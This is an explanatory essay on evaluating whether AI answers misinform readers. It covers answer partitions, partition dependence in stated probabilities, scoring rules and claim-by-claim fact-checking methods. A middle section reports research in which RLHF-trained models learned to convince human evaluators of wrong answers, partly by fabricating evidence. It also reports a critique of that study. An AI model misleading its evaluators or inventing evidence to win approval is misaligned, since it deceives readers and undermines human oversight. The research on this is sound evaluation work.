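The natural answers to a question often don't form a partition, because all of them may be wrong. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has the answers yes and no, but neither is right if the meeting never took place. Cross and Roelofsen call "The meeting did not take place" a corrective answer, because it denies something the question presupposes. Most theorists don't count corrective answers among a question's direct answers, so an evaluator who uses the direct answers as cells has to add one for the case where the presupposition is false.

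Suppose a reader knows that the Golden Gate Bridge lost the record for the longest main span in 1964, and asks in which decade it regained it. It never did. She thinks the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s are equally likely, and gives "never" a small credence. The table shows her credences after each of two possible answers.

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
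| After "It never did" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| After "In the 1980s" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With all four cells, her logarithmic score improves from 2.30 to 0.16 after the correct answer and worsens to 3.00 after the false one. If the evaluator leaves out "never" and rescales the other credences to add up to one, each decade still has a credence of one third after the correct answer, so her score doesn't change, whichever decade the evaluator marks as true. The false answer then raises the credence in the 1980s from 0.33 to 0.89. If the evaluator marks the 1980s as true, perhaps because whoever wrote the question believed it, the false answer improves her score from 1.10 to 0.11.

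Conditional questions need a similar cell. If someone asks whether Bill will come to dinner if Ann does, the evaluator should include a cell in which Ann doesn't come.

Some questions have no fact of the matter, such as whether the bridge looks better at dawn or at dusk. An evaluator scoring answers to such a question can add the cell "neither, because it is a matter of taste". Often, though, a question only needs to be more specific. The bridge opened to pedestrians on 27 May 1937 and to cars the next day, so "On which day did it open?" has a definite answer once the evaluator says which opening she means.

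"Not yet known" needs different treatment. Either there is life on Mars or there isn't, so those two cells form a complete partition, even though nobody can yet say which is true. Adding "nobody knows" as a third cell would break the partition, because it is true alongside one of the other two. The evaluator can wait for the facts, or she can ask about the evidence instead, with the cells "established that there is life", "established that there is not" and "not established either way". Under the evidence partition, an answer that convinces the reader that scientists have found life on Mars is misinformation today, even if they find some next year.

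A refusal to answer is a message, not a state of the world. It doesn't change the year the bridge opened, so a list of possible years needs no cell for it. The evaluator measures the reader's credences after a refusal, as after any other reply. Usually they won't have changed, so the refusal has neither informed nor misinformed the reader. But a person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat and gets a refusal may conclude that it is poisonous.

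### States defined by the answer

Some states, such as the year a bridge opened, are fixed before anyone asks a model about them. The state "this output is correct" instead depends on what the model outputs. An evaluator may have few other states to use for a request such as "write me a program", where the reader has to decide whether to run the program she receives.

With states of this kind, the reader's prior has to be her credence that an output she hasn't read is correct, so she can only estimate how likely the model is to get this sort of thing right. Her posterior is her credence that the output is correct after reading it. The difference between the two shows how reading the output changed her trust in it, which can differ sharply from what she learned about the subject.

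Suppose a reader assigns a credence of 0.1 to each year from 1930 to 1939 as the year the bridge opened, and 0.9 to the model getting it right. The model then hedges, so she only partly believes its answer.

| Answer | Credence in 1937 | Scored on the year | Credence that the output is correct | Scored on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1937, I think", which she believes to degree 0.7 | 0.10 to 0.70 | improvement | 0.90 to 0.70, and it is correct | misinformation |
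| "1936, I think", which she believes to degree 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.04 | misinformation | 0.90 to 0.60, and it is incorrect | improvement |

The correct answer taught her the year but did not match what she expected of the model. The false answer moved her away from the right year, but it also correctly made her less sure that the model was right.

These states also make it hard to compare models. Suppose two models both answer "1937" and both leave the reader 0.95 confident in that answer. If the evaluator scores her belief about the year, each model improves her logarithmic score from 2.30 to 0.05. If the evaluator scores her belief about whether the output is correct, a model that she had given a 0.9 chance of being correct improves her score by 0.05, and one that she had given a 0.6 chance improves it by 0.46. The less trusted model gets more than eight times the credit for the same answer.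 If one model had answered "1936" instead, the evaluator would have been scoring the two models on different states, because "this output is correct" would have meant that the bridge opened in 1936 for that model and in 1937 for the other.

A list of this kind needs a cell for refusals, which are neither correct nor incorrect, and a standard of correctness that the output could fail to meet.

In claim-by-claim scoring, an evaluator takes a statement from the answer and asks readers who haven't seen the answer how likely the statement is to be true. This gives a prior about the world rather than about an unread output, but the model still determines which statements the evaluator asks about.

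### How the list affects the credences people report

The probabilities people state shift towards equal shares for whatever cells they have in mind, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. So when an evaluator merges or splits cells, the stated probabilities don't add up as credences should.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked students the same question in two ways. Some judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, with a median answer of 0.30. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, with a median of 0.15. The first wording suggests two cells, Sunday hottest or not, which would each get 1/2 if probability were divided equally. The second suggests seven cells, one for each day, which would each get 1/7, or about 0.14.

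To check whether the second wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich used an event that covered most of the cells, the warmest day falling on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the seven-cell wording should raise the answers. The mean was 0.72 with that wording and 0.61 with the two-cell wording.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of the studies with 603 Americans. The effect was generally weaker but still appeared in most of the probability questions. The medians for Sunday were 24% and 15%, and the means for a weekday were 57% and 67%. They found no clear effect on a question about which company's shares would rise most. The wording also did not affect whether people took a sure $10 or a gamble on those shares that could pay $50. In the original study, 23% had taken the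 gamble under the two-cell wording and 11% under the other.

When an evaluator gives readers a form to fill in, the task is closer to the experiments in Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), where people wrote a probability for every cell on a printed list. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes two of them. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision-making for a living, gave probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw five ranges, with only the last above 1,000, and their median probability for more than 1,000 members was 12%. The other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000, and their median was 27%.

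In the other experiment, business students estimated where two stock indexes would end the year. For the Jakarta index, which they knew almost nothing about, the median probability of closing at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one of four cells and 75% when it was split into three of the four. Giving every cell an equal probability would produce exactly these figures. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the corresponding medians were 25% and 50%. Knowledge weakens the effect, but people often consult a model about things they don't know.

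The list can therefore affect a verdict in a way that the arithmetic of merging doesn't capture. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the bridge's opening gives 1937 a credence of 0.5 on a form with the cells "1937" and "another year in the 1930s", but 0.1 on a form with a cell for each year of that decade. If she then reads a hedged answer that leaves her at 0.4 on either form, the answer is misinformation on the first form and an improvement on the second.

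Leftover cells are especially likely to get too little probability. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to judge the probabilities of various reasons why a car might fail to start. When they removed some of the named causes, all of the probability of those causes should have moved to "all other causes". Only part of it did, and the rest went to the remaining named causes. An evaluator who groups many possibilities under "something else" should expect the same from readers. Mentioning the possibilities inside the cell may not help. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton. Naming Wharton's main rivals within that cell did not raise the probability people gave it, but they gave the other schools more in total when each rival had its own cell.

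Using the same form before and after the answer removes part of the problem. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model a stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's real credence, an equal share for each cell, and her answers to earlier questions. If we ignore the earlier questions and let *w* be the weight on the equal share, an expert with real credence *c* in one of *n* cells states *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*c*. If *w* and *n* stay the same, every stated credence moves in the same direction as the real one, but by less, so Skyrms's test and the logarithmic score give the same verdicts as they would for the real credences.

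But *w* may well fall as a reader learns more about the subject. Suppose there are four cells, her real credence in the true one rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Her stated credence then drops from 0.175 to 0.146, so the answer looks like misinformation although it moved her slightly towards the truth. An evaluator can check for this by giving some readers a form that divides the cells differently and seeing whether the result changes. To keep readers' earlier responses from influencing their later ones, the evaluator can take the "before" credences from one group and the "after" credences from another, but this no longer shows how any particular reader's credences changed.

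The problem remains when a language model replaces human readers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the probabilities that models assigned to equally likely outcomes when completing a text. The models often favoured particular options, such as the first one listed.

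## Judging the whole answer as correct or incorrect

The whole-answer partition may suit an evaluator with thousands of answers to judge, because each answer needs only one label, correct or incorrect. To assign the labels, she needs a reference answer obtained beforehand and a rule for deciding whether free-form text matches it.

The reference answer to "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" is "1937", but the grading rule also has to cover replies such as "27 May 1937", "the late 1930s", "1937 or 1938" and "1937, a year after the Empire State Building". Most graders would accept "27 May 1937" because it includes the right year. "The late 1930s" is true but may be too vague to count. The last reply gives the right year but makes a false comparison, since the Empire State Building opened in 1931. Its label depends on whether the rule covers only the year or everything the answer says.

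The evaluator also needs the reader's credence in the true cell before and after she reads the answer. This partition depends on the model's output, so the reader's earlier credence is usually just her trust in an answer she hasn't seen.

Grading mistakes seriously distort the results under this partition. If a grader marks a correct answer as incorrect, the true and false cells change places, and a reader who rightly became more confident now looks misinformed. Suppose 5% of answers misinform their readers, the rest inform them, and the grader mislabels 5% of answers at random. The grader will then report misinformation in 9.5% of cases, and half of those reports will be false alarms.

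### One verdict per answer, two verdicts per batch

With two cells, Skyrms's test and the accuracy test always agree about a single answer, because any probability that the true cell loses goes to the false one. But the logarithmic and Brier scores can disagree about a batch of answers, because they measure the size of a change differently. They disagree, for example, when one answer raises a reader's credence in the true cell from 0.30 to 0.50 and another lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01.

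| Shift in credence in the true cell | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 1.20 to 0.69: better by 0.51 | 0.98 to 0.50: better by 0.48 |
| 0.05 to 0.01 | 3.00 to 4.61: worse by 1.61 | 1.80 to 1.96: worse by 0.16 |
| Both together | worse by 1.10 | better by 0.32 |

Evaluators can ignore this difference if they report only how many answers misinformed their readers, but if they report an average, they have to say which score they used.

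### Convincing people without being right more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to applying this measure to real readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. To find out whether RLHF makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing, they had people judge answers the same model gave before and after RLHF.

Their question-answering task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had two options, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had voted for most often. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which was correct. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it, but the label depended only on the choice.

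In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two different reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments, and the other trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing just the two simplest tests, which were the ones the untrained model's programs passed most often. This was meant to imitate human checking, since people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward imitated people's verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different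 people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and the full set of tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

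| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

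Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. When a question had only two options, both versions must have chosen the same wrong one, so the evaluators were responding to a difference in the arguments. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong on these questions more than half the time.

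The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people either.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the correct labels and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. But the arguments for question answering were generally unconvincing and led many evaluators to answer "unsure". By the accuracy test, a correct choice may do little to inform a reader who is still unsure after reading the argument for it.

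### Confidence after reading, but not before

Wen and colleagues warn against treating the five confidence levels as true probabilities. To discourage people from answering 50%, they chose payments that did not form a proper scoring rule. A programming evaluator who reported full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. One who reported 75% earned $4 or $2, and one who reported being unsure earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 for claiming to be certain, $3 for claiming to be 75% confident and $2 for telling the truth. For question answering, a correct decision earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50, so people earned nothing extra for reporting their confidence accurately.

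A payment based on the Brier score would remove the incentive to exaggerate. For example, an evaluator could pay $9 minus $8 times the squared difference between the reader's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct program as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The payment still ranges from $1 to $9, but a reader who is really 75% confident now expects to earn $7.50 by reporting 75% and $7 by reporting 100%.

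As a measure of misinformation, the study most lacks the evaluator's credence from before she read the answer, and better payments wouldn't supply it. Suppose she finishes with 75% confidence in the wrong option. We can't tell from the data whether the passage alone would have left her at 50%, in which case the model misinformed her, or at 90%, in which case the model moved her towards the truth.

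The study does compare messages with each other, as Sobel does to define deception. The answers produced after RLHF left people wrong more often than those produced before it, but this doesn't tell us whether either set was worse than no answer. That would be easy to test for question answering. The two options exist before the model chooses, so a researcher could give people the passage, ask how likely each option is, and only then show them the model's choice and argument. Programming tasks have no such options, so an evaluator could report only how much she trusts a program she hasn't seen.

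### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and noticed that their trained models gave the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced the problem to the training code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens. In a check using GPT-4o, the model classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

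The critics repaired the setting that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model justify its choice before stating it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study found almost no change. (The training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%.) When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the whole story accounted for most of the gain.

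They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering setting or the programming setting. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly truncates texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. The critics answered that the earlier judges had other information, and that the original paper never mentioned the truncation.

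The study's finding about its human readers still holds after the critique. They had the passage, and they approved more incorrect answers after the model's training than before it, whatever caused the model to write as it did. But the critique weakens the inference to RLHF as developers normally practise it, where a model that can read the source may gain more from correct answers than from merely convincing ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. Until someone shows the repaired model's answers to people, we won't know whether the 28% it still gets wrong are unusually convincing.

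### Correct choices with invented evidence

A model that sees only the opening of a story and always chooses B will be right about half the time. A correct-or-incorrect label gives full credit to those lucky guesses and to whatever the model wrote to support them.

Wen and colleagues found that their model tended to fabricate evidence both before and after RLHF, and that people found the fabrications more convincing after RLHF. In one example, a question about open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. That answer is labeled incorrect only because the option was wrong. If the model had invented similar statistics to support the right option, the answer would have been labeled correct and the evaluator's approval would have counted as a success.

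Suppose an invented survey raises a reader's credence in the right option from 0.5 to 0.9, and her credence that the survey exists from 0.05 to 0.85. Her logarithmic score improves from 0.69 to 0.11 on the choice but worsens from 0.05 to 1.90 on the survey. Her total worsens from 0.74 to 2.00, but an evaluator who grades only the choice will report an improvement.

She could adopt a stricter grading rule. Chandna and colleagues instruct their reward model to give a high score when both the choice and the argument are correct, a medium score when only the choice is correct, and a low score when both are wrong. To turn these levels into a partition, she would have to add a cell for a sound argument attached to the wrong choice. An evaluator who still wants two cells can count an output as correct only if both its choice and its argument are correct. The answer with the invented survey then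 moves to the incorrect cell, and a reader who becomes more confident that the output is correct has been misinformed.

### Why long answers fail

A rule that requires everything in an answer to be true becomes harder to satisfy as the answer gets longer. If an answer makes 40 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would have to be 99.7% likely to be true.

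| Number of claims, each 98% likely to be true | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 13% |

Short answers can therefore score better even when their claims are less reliable. Five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have a 59% chance of all being true. An evaluator who compares models this way may prefer one that gets 10% of its claims wrong to one that gets 2% wrong, just because the first writes less.

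Claims in a real answer are seldom independent. For example, whether most claims about a bridge are true may depend on whether the model has confused it with another bridge. If each of 40 claims has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 45% if the claims are independent. It could be as high as 98% if the claims are always all true or all false together, or as low as 20% if no two errors ever occur in the same answer. An evaluator who wants the actual figure has to count the answers in which every claim is true.

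The effect also distorts verdicts about readers. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about a subject gives each of 40 claims a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. She then reads an answer that makes all 40 claims, one of which is false, and her credence in each rises to 0.98. Her credence that all 40 are true rises from almost zero to 0.45, so her credence in the true cell, "at least one of them is false", falls from nearly 1 to 0.55. The answer is therefore misinformation by every test, although it moved her towards the truth on 39 of the 40 claims. If the evaluator instead starts from the reader's credence that an unread answer of that length is entirely correct, which might reasonably be 0.45 already, her credence has not changed and the answer passes.

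One remedy is to tolerate a few errors. If errors are independent, the 40-claim answer has an 81% chance of containing at most one false claim and a 95% chance of containing at most two. Raising the tolerance from zero to two therefore more than doubles the pass rate, even though the answers are the same. Another remedy is to grade only the claim that responds to the question, which removes the effect of length but leaves false claims elsewhere in the answer unpenalized.

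### Near misses and the distance from the truth

An almost correct answer gets the same label as a badly wrong one. Wen and colleagues show two incorrect programs for the same problem. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the tests, and the one written after passed 26.8%. Both are labeled incorrect, though the worse program was also harder to catch because its code was difficult to follow and it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

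With only two cells, correct and incorrect, changing the score won't separate nearly correct answers from badly wrong ones. The evaluator has to split the incorrect cell and then use a score that treats some false cells as closer to the truth than others, which the plain logarithmic and Brier scores don't do.

Douven's *Scoring in Context* recommends the ranked probability score when the cells have a natural order, as years and exam grades do. For each cell in order, the evaluator adds up the reader's credence in that cell and all the cells before it. She compares this running total with the truth, which is 0 before the true cell and 1 from there on, and squares the difference. She then adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of cells. Douven illustrates the score with three colleagues who predict the grade of a student who gets a C.

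| Colleague | Credence in A, B and C | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.185 |
| Frank | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.225 |
| Emma | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.305 |

All three assigned the same credence to the true answer, so their logarithmic scores are equal. Frank has the best Brier score because he divided the remaining credence evenly. David comes first only under the ranked probability score, because he thought a B more likely than an A.

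Suppose each year from 1837 to 1938 is a cell, and the correct year for the bridge is 1937. Before the final division, the ranked probability score is 1 for a reader who is certain of 1938 and 100 for a reader who is certain of 1837, one point for each year of error. But the score uses only the order of the cells. If the evaluator lists only 1837, 1937 and 1938, both readers score 1, because each is one cell away from the truth. With two cells, the ranked probability score is half the Brier score.

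In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that proper scores can't fully respect nearness to the truth. Under his Proximity condition, if someone's credence is spread over several false cells, moving all of it to the closest one should not make her less accurate. Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. Anna is certain that it will be hot and dry, while Ben gives credence one half each to "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Both outcomes get one of the two facts wrong, so they are equally close to the truth, and Proximity implies that Anna is at least as accurate as Ben.

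We can now score their credences in "hot" and in "rainy", with a penalty of 1 for being certain of a falsehood and 0 for being certain of a truth. Anna is right about the heat and wrong about the rain, so her total is 1. Ben has a credence of one half in each. If he reported certainty about one of them instead, he would expect a penalty of one half, since he thinks he is as likely to be wrong as right. A strictly proper score must give his honest report a lower expected penalty than that, so his two penalties add up to less than 1. (Under the Brier score they are 0.25 each.) Ben is therefore more accurate than Anna, which violates Proximity. Oddie proves that the conflict remains under many other weightings of the propositions, provided the total is a weighted sum of bounded penalties.

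Dunn, in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, responds by rejecting Proximity. He thinks nearness is only one aspect of accuracy, and that someone like Anna has overcommitted to one particular falsehood. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, agrees that it matters how evenly people spread their credence over falsehoods. She asks only that nearness count when other things are equal. Suppose two readers have the same credences, except that their credences in two years on the same side of the true year are swapped. The reader with more credence in the nearer year should then score better.

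She proves that some proper scores meet this requirement, including the Brier score summed over propositions such as "the bridge opened in or before 1936", one for each year. Apart from scaling, this sum is the ranked probability score. Her proofs cover only certain kinds of distance between possible worlds, but McCutcheon (2023), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, showed that for every finite set of worlds some proper score values nearness in her sense.

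Even these scores don't always favour the nearer error. Suppose the true year is 1937 and a reader gives 1935 a credence of 0.9. If she puts the remaining 0.1 on 1936, a year from the truth, her ranked probability score before division is 1.81. If she puts it on 1939, two years from the truth, she gets a better score, 1.64. The later year helps because it lies on the other side of 1937 and partly offsets her main mistake. Schoenfield discusses a similar case.

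Dunn and Schoenfield have the stronger position for judging how answers affect readers. Anna will leave her umbrella at home, while Ben, who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, may well take his. A measure under which Anna counted as at least as accurate as Ben would reward answers for making people certain of something false, as long as it was close to the truth.

Douven adds that the right scoring rule depends on its purpose. An evaluator might weight each false cell by its distance from whichever cell turns out to be true. Douven proves that every such rule is improper. Under one of them, David would expect a lower penalty if he changed his credences without learning anything. If he kept doing this, he would end up with credences of 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, as would Emma and Frank. It would be absurd for them to assess their own beliefs with such a rule, but it can't influence what people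 report if they don't know about it. Douven suggests that researchers could even pay people by a proper score and use an improper one for their own analysis.

Most prose answers can't be ordered the way years or grades can, so the evaluator must decide which propositions to count when judging how near an answer is to the truth. If tomorrow will be hot and rainy and she counts heat and rain, "cold and dry" contains two errors and "cold and rainy" contains one. If she instead counts heat and whether heat and rain go together (hot and rainy, or cold and dry), "cold and dry" contains one error and "cold and rainy" contains two.

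## Judging each claim in the answer separately

An evaluator who counts the errors in an answer first needs a list of things the answer could have got wrong. In claim-by-claim scoring, the answer's own claims supply this list. The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the claims from the answer.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as opinions.
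4. Verify the remaining claims against a source.
5. Obtain the reader's credence in each claim before and after she reads the answer.
6. Score each change in credence and add up the scores.

Fact-checkers already carry out the first four steps, often using language models for most of the work. The last two steps turn a list of true and false claims into a measure of misinformation. Suppose a reader's credences change as follows when she reads the answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

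| Claim | Fact | Reader's credence in the claim | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1937 | true | 0.10 to 0.90 | 2.30 to 0.11: better by 2.20 |
| It joins San Francisco to Marin County | true | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.51 to 0.05: better by 0.46 |
| It still has the longest main span | false | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.36 to 2.30: worse by 1.95 |

Her total improves from 3.17 to 2.46. The answer informed her overall by the accuracy test, although she now firmly believes something false about the record. Facts that the answer leaves out don't affect the total, so an evaluator who cares about omissions needs a fact list.

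### FActScore and its successors

Much current work on checking claims builds on FActScore, a measure introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. Other freelancers then labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A biography's score is the share of its facts labelled as supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

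Min and colleagues chose a unit smaller than the sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score also depended heavily on which facts were excluded. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about, and these facts still counted toward the total. Excluding them would raise its score to about 85%.

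A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven conflicted with a page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if it were true. Five were subjective, three were labelling mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself. An evaluator who treats "not supported" as "false" will therefore sometimes report that a true claim misinformed the reader. She can avoid this by scoring only the claims that her source confirms or contradicts.

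Later researchers have mostly kept this design and refined its steps. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the original assumptions, including that every fact matters equally. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which uses a language model in three stages. The model first removes unverifiable content. It then looks for ambiguous wording, and discards the whole sentence if the context doesn't make clear which meaning readers would choose. Finally, it splits what is left into claims that make sense on their own.

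Discarding ambiguous sentences makes fact-checking more reliable, but it is a drawback in a study of readers. Suppose a model writes that AI has improved solar power and farming at two companies, when it improved solar power at one and farming at the other. A reader may wrongly believe that both companies made both improvements, but Claimify may have discarded the sentence that caused this belief.

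Making a claim stand alone is also hard. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith expresses support for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker given only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible and checking both, since the missing context matters only if the verdicts differ.

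Adding context can also introduce errors. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) show how "He was a director" could become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false although Tarantino is a director. They scored the same biographies in several ways. The average score was 33.0% when they only split the sentences, 46.0% when they then added context to each claim, and 61.5% when they added the context before splitting and showed it to the checker beside each claim. Some of this increase may be spurious, because adding context first can make the checker verify the same background fact many times.

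In long research reports, a claim may depend on evidence given for an earlier one. *DEER* (2025) describes a method that sorts claims into six types and traces some back to the claims they refer to, so a checker can find the relevant evidence.

### How splitting changes the score

In the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1937 and still has the longest main span in the world," the first half is true and the second is false. The table shows four ways to split the sentence into claims. In each split, every claim follows from the sentence, and the claims together cover its full content. Precision is the share of claims that are true.

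| Claims | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in May 1937; its main span is the longest in the world | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| It opened in 1937; it opened in May; it has a main span; that span is the longest in the world | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| The same four claims, and also: it exists; it has opened | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| It opened in May 1937; its main span is the longest in the world; it is longer than any in New York; it is longer than any in Japan | 1 | 3 | 25% |

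An evaluator can therefore give the same sentence a precision of 25% or 83% without misreporting its content. The score rises if the evaluator splits the true part into more claims and falls if the false part is split instead.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the method of splitting an answer into claims affects its score. They used seven methods to split biographies of 500 people from each of 12 models, now several generations old. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest figure came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other six methods ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The methods that produced the most and the fewest claims, 43.5 and 20.2 per biography, both averaged 33.0%.

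Over thousands of biographies, finer splitting seems to have increased the numbers of true and false claims by about the same proportion. Comparisons between models were less stable. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT under six of the splitting methods but lower under the grammatical one. Two versions of the Vicuna model swapped ranks when the researchers gave the splitting model fewer worked examples, although their scores differed by only about a point in both cases.

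### Why faithful extraction doesn't settle the number of claims

Language models can now extract claims from an answer very reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Of these, 409 (99.8%) were faithful to the answer and 397 made sense on their own. The model missed only three claims.

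Requiring each claim to follow from the answer doesn't determine how finely to split the answer. If a claim follows from a sentence, so does everything the claim implies. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits into one claim for each state, but an extractor could continue with "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that splitting "lacks a clear endpoint" and leave it out of their criteria for good extraction.

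The choice of unit also changes the results. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Claims are also easier to grade consistently. Two grading models agreed on 92% of a sample of Gemini's claims and 82% of its sentences. This consistency is a good reason to use claims, but it doesn't show which set of claims to use.

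One response is to penalize overlap. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) tests a list of claims in three ways. Completeness measures whether the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that follow from it. The third measure, semantic entropy, groups two claims in the same cluster if either implies the other. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all clusters, where *p* is the share of claims in each cluster. It is high when there are many claims in separate clusters, and repetition lowers it.

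For the bridge sentence, the list of two claims has an entropy of 0.69. The list of four has an entropy of 1.04, because "that span is the longest in the world" implies "it has a main span", so the two share a cluster. The list of six has an entropy of zero, because every other claim implies that the bridge exists, so all six share one cluster. The test therefore favors the list of four and rejects the padded list. But an extractor could raise the entropy of the list of four to 1.33 by replacing "it opened in 1937" with "it opened in the 1930s" and "it opened in a year ending in 7". Together these are equivalent to the original claim, but neither implies the other, so they form separate clusters. This split is unnatural, but it meets the requirements of faithfulness, completeness and lack of overlap.

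In their study of the seven methods, Wanner and colleagues used Bertrand Russell's logical atomism to look for a point at which to stop splitting claims. In the method they prefer, each claim gives one thing a property or relates two things. Someone extracting claims can use this rule to decide when to stop only if they already know what counts as a single property. "Opened in 1937" could be one property, or it could be two, the decade and the final digit of the year.

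### Miller's weather example

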